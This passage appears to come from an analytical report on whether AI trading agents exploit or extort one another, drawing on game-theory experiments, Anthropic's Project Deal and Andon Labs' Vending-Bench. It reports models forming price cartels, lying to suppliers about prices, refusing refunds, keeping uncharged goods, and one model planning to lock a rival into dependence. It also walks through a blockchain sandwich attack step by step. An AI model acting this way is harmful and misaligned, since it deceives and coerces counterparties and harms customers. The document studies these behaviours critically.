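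A model's understanding of a game also doesn't reliably predict how it plays. Huynh and colleagues asked their models, in separate calls, whether contributing or keeping everything would pay more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. Asking an agent whether it would pay an extortioner therefore probably wouldn't establish whether it will. When the prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. An agent told to care only about its company's profit may therefore behave quite differently from the agents researchers tested with a neutral prompt.

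Models' training data also includes a great deal of game theory. Jung and colleagues labelled the moves C and D and used the field's most familiar payoffs, so a model could draw on that material, including the finding that tit-for-tat does well. Changing the story may not prevent this, since both models Willis and colleagues tested still wrote strategies taken from game theory when the game was described as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. If models do this whenever a situation has the right structure, the tests may predict real behaviour better than critics fear. But a real purchasing agent receives invoices, delivery dates and excuses rather than a table of payoffs, and it first has to detect that the late deliveries follow its refusals.

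Language models may not be good at noticing how an opponent responds to their moves. Willis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that chose one move at a time failed to recognise that an opponent was copying them. A model that misses such a simple pattern would be hard to extort without an explicit threat, because it would not learn that paying prevents the delays. It would also keep buying from the extortioner. Newer models with better records of past deals might see the pattern and so be easier to extort.

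Most of the games are also too short to show what a model would eventually learn. Agents played five rounds with each neighbour in the network study and 30 against the extortionate programs, where they knew when the game would end. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, extortion overtook generosity only in the 500-round games against an opponent known to be a machine. The 30-round results don't rule out a similar change in Qwen in longer games. A trading agent that deals with the same seller every day would pass 30 rounds in a month.

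Finally, averages can hide the differences between individuals that selection acts on. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They compared nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates, and then studied the one closest to the human average. On a grid of 625 players, the model's overall cooperation changed over time in a similar way to people's, but individual cooperation rates varied much less among its copies than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively.

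In the evolutionary models, a population escapes from extortion because one of its members tries a different strategy, and copies that play so similarly would probably do that less often. The network experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured how often individuals cooperated, not how they responded to threats. But it suggests that a market contains fewer different strategies than agents.

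## Trial markets and automated trading in the field

An agent in a real market has to find someone to trade with, work out what the goods are worth and agree on a price. In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agents do all of this to trade its employees' belongings.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking their owners for approval.

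Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to swap the goods. The evidence about unequal agents comes from the mixed runs. No goods changed hands in those, but participants didn't know which run was real until the end.

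| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher (not statistically significant) |

The average item sold for about $20. People averaged five or six deals per run, so a weaker agent cost its owner about $13 in worse prices, in addition to the deals it missed.

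Anthropic also reports a larger gap of $5.55, with Opus sellers getting an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. When the comparison is limited to the same items, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45, so the rest probably reflects differences in the items sold. Anthropic acknowledges that even the smaller estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

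The agents seem to have got these prices through ordinary skill. When selling one participant's lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60, attracted several interested buyers and sold it for $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

But a skilled negotiator can still exploit people, depending on how it divides the gains. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $30. If two equally good agents settle on $20, each side gains $10. If the buyer's agent is weaker and pays $2.45 more, the seller gains $12.45 and the buyer $7.55, which is uneven but hardly exploitation. If the seller's limit were $17 and the buyer's $23, the same $2.45 would leave the seller with $5.45 and the buyer with $0.55, a ratio of about ten to one. With a total gain of $9.80, the ratio would be three to one, which is the split an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets.

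Project Deal's main results compare prices, not gains, so they can't show how many deals were that lopsided. A single bad price on a second-hand ruby is probably best called a lost negotiation. It would become exploitation if the same people kept accepting poor shares of the gains, which is more likely if they don't notice.

Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weak evidence either way, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. However, these people ranked the results after seeing all four runs side by side, while a real customer would see only one.

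Users who can't tell that their agent is getting poor terms have no reason to switch to a better one, so its counterparties can keep collecting the difference. The stronger agent also spreads more slowly, because its users don't know how much they are gaining. Selection among strategies would work faster where someone compares prices across thousands of deals, as a developer or a platform could.

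Telling an agent to be tough didn't help much. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because their agents asked for higher prices. Buyers who did the same didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Instructions also mattered in the climate game, where a sentence about self-interest cut Claude's contributions to almost nothing. An instruction may easily change whether a model contributes at all but do little to improve its haggling.

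Project Deal was a poor test of extortion. Colleagues were selling personal belongings to each other, mostly one item at a time, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. An agent could refuse an offer it disliked, but it had no continuing relationship in which to punish anyone. Anthropic expects companies' agents to have different incentives, and it mentions the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message so that the agent reading it does something its owner wouldn't want. A seller that could do this wouldn't need to threaten a buying agent or out-negotiate it.

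### Vending machines on the same street

Agents had more time to form relationships, and to abuse them, in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI models run businesses. The simulation gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one year. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers are dishonest and charge unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Under the model's instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

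In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can trade with one another, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the agents knew their rivals were also AI, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

The models in the July 2026 games were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. A cartel is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, since each can take customers from the others by cutting its own price. Opus 5 often did so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on Andon Labs' account, reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol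 and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and ways of dividing products between the machines.

Breaking a price truce exploits a rival without any threat, and the rival can end the exploitation by cutting its own price too. The cartel harms customers, who gain when it breaks down.

Some of the press coverage made this look more profitable than it was. Vending Times (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed quotes a headline saying that the model colluded with its rivals "to win". But on Andon Labs' own leaderboard, $11,181.87 is Opus 5's average from solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with. The arena balances that TechFeed gives are different:

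| Model | Truces broken | Final arena balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | About $3,200 |

Opus 5 therefore came second, which removes the main evidence that breaking truces was profitable. The result doesn't establish that breaking them hurt Opus 5, because the $400 gap is small compared with the uncertainty in these models' solo averages, which is more than $1,000 either way.

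### Profit without a cartel

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four more arena games with three newer models. None of them colluded, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and xAI's Grok 4.7 $7,930. Together they made about $26,600 per game, compared with $17,600 for the three models in July. These balances don't suggest that a model has to collude to do well, but they also don't measure what a cartel costs or earns, because the newer models may simply be better at buying and selling.

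Andon Labs also ran each of the new models six times on its own. Here are their balances with those of two earlier models:

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every arena game |
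| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |

Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the solo runs in this table. Giving up price-fixing can't explain the difference, because the solo runs have no rivals. In the arena, Opus 5.5 made about $1,100 more than Opus 5 had, though against different opponents.

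GPT-6 Astra, the highest earner in the table, never lied, which is reassuring about selection by profit. But companies also consider costs. A year's run costs $810 in usage fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which did lie. After these fees, Astra leads by only about $380, and a company with a small budget might well choose Sol and end up with a dishonest agent without having wanted one.

Behavior also changed from one Claude model to the next, and each change affected every copy of the new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often than earlier models and was less deceptive, but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deception and attempts to gain power over others.

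### False quotes and dependent customers

The lies to suppliers were mostly about prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

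A false quote can exploit a supplier by getting it to accept a smaller share than it needed to. This isn't extortion, because a supplier that refuses loses only the sale. A supplier that can't check the quote will probably believe the next false one too.

Fable 5 came closer to extortion. In one game it planned to sell stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, and then to dictate the competitor's prices. It described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

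Suppose the competitor saves $300 a month by buying from Fable 5 instead of its next-best supplier. Fable 5 could then demand that the competitor keep its retail price high, and stop deliveries if it didn't. The competitor would obey as long as this cost it less than $300 a month. Whether the demand is extortion depends on the default. If the competitor could return to its old supplier on the old terms, it would be no worse off than before it began trading with Fable 5, and Fable 5 would only be driving a hard bargain. If the old supplier had gone out of business or found other customers, losing the deliveries would leave the competitor worse off than if it had never accepted the cheap stock. If Fable 5 made money on every delivery, it would be giving up profit by stopping them, solely to punish disobedience, as the late-delivering seller does.

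A single agent can exert this kind of control if it supplies many others. A wholesaler with 300 dependent customers could enforce its retail prices one customer at a time, as in the two-sided markets where extortion did best in theory. However, Andon Labs' account of Fable 5 describes only a plan involving a single rival.

### Trading around other people's orders

On public blockchains, bots can exploit other traders without negotiating with them. Many exchanges there set prices by a fixed formula, and orders often wait in public view before they take effect. In a sandwich attack, a bot that sees a large purchase coming buys just before it and sells just after it.

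Imagine an exchange that holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000, with a formula that keeps the product of these two numbers constant. A user who spends $1,000 would normally get 909 tokens. Because the price might move while the order is waiting, the user agrees to accept up to 5 per cent fewer. The attack then has three steps:

1. The bot spends $272 and gets 265 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The user's order goes through. The $1,000 now buys only 864 tokens, just within the limit.
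3. The bot sells its 265 tokens for $327.

The bot makes $55 before fees. The user is 45 tokens short, and those tokens would be worth almost exactly $55 at the price after the last sale.

The user could set a stricter limit. If the order allowed for at most 1 per cent fewer tokens, the bot's profit would fall to about $11, which fees might wipe out. But a strict limit makes the order more likely to fail when ordinary trading moves the price. Sending the order privately would hide it from most bots, but the recipient could still exploit it.

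If ten bots see the same order, they can bid against each other to have their trades placed around it, and each would pay up to $55. This competition passes most of the profit to whoever decides the order of transactions, but the user still loses 45 tokens, the same as with one bot. Unlike extortioners in a single population, these bots take their profit from a separate group of users, so the number of bots affects who keeps the money more than how much the users lose.

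A sandwich attack involves no threat, and the user has nobody to refuse. It resembles extortion only in that the loss can look like bad luck. A user who gets 864 tokens instead of 909 may assume the price moved and keep trading the same way.

### What extortion would look like in the records

None of these markets provides a documented case of one deployed agent extorting another in repeated trade. Project Deal was too short, Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation, and the blockchain bots don't need anyone to give in. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that run seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-related companies, choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. But these agents sell to people, who can complain about an unfair price in the office chat.

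The lack of a known case in such places is weak evidence that extortion doesn't happen there, because implicit extortion would be hard to recognise from ordinary business records. Anthropic could measure the price gap in Project Deal because agents sold the same items in parallel markets, and Andon Labs could identify lies because it could read the models' private reasoning. A company whose agent is trading with a stranger's agent has no parallel market for comparison and can't read the other agent's private reasoning.

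Suppose the purchaser with 300 sellers tries to identify extortioners by their late deliveries. Honest sellers are late 10 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, while an extortioner is late after every refusal. An honest seller would be late after each of three refusals only once in a thousand times, but among 300 honest sellers, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would be. With five refusals per seller, the chance of at least one false alarm drops to 0.3 per cent.

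The purchaser may never collect that many refusals. An agent that has learned to pay the $50 premium on 99 days out of 100 would take 500 days to refuse one seller five times. Meanwhile, almost all of the seller's recorded deliveries would be on time. Extortion therefore leaves less evidence when it succeeds, because the seller doesn't punish customers who pay.

A company could test for extortion by having its agent refuse premiums on randomly chosen days and comparing delivery times. Five refusals would cost the company $150 more than paying if the seller is an extortioner, and would save it $250 if the seller delivers on time anyway. The test would show whether refusals cause delays, but not why. A seller that is short of lorries and offers priority for a fee would produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the goods were ready to ship, and the seller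 keeps that record.

The agent's written reasoning might reveal its motive, as Fable 5's did, but an agent can also learn to deliver late whenever a customer refuses to pay extra, without ever describing this as a punishment. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, so they are more likely to include threatening emails than late deliveries of this kind.
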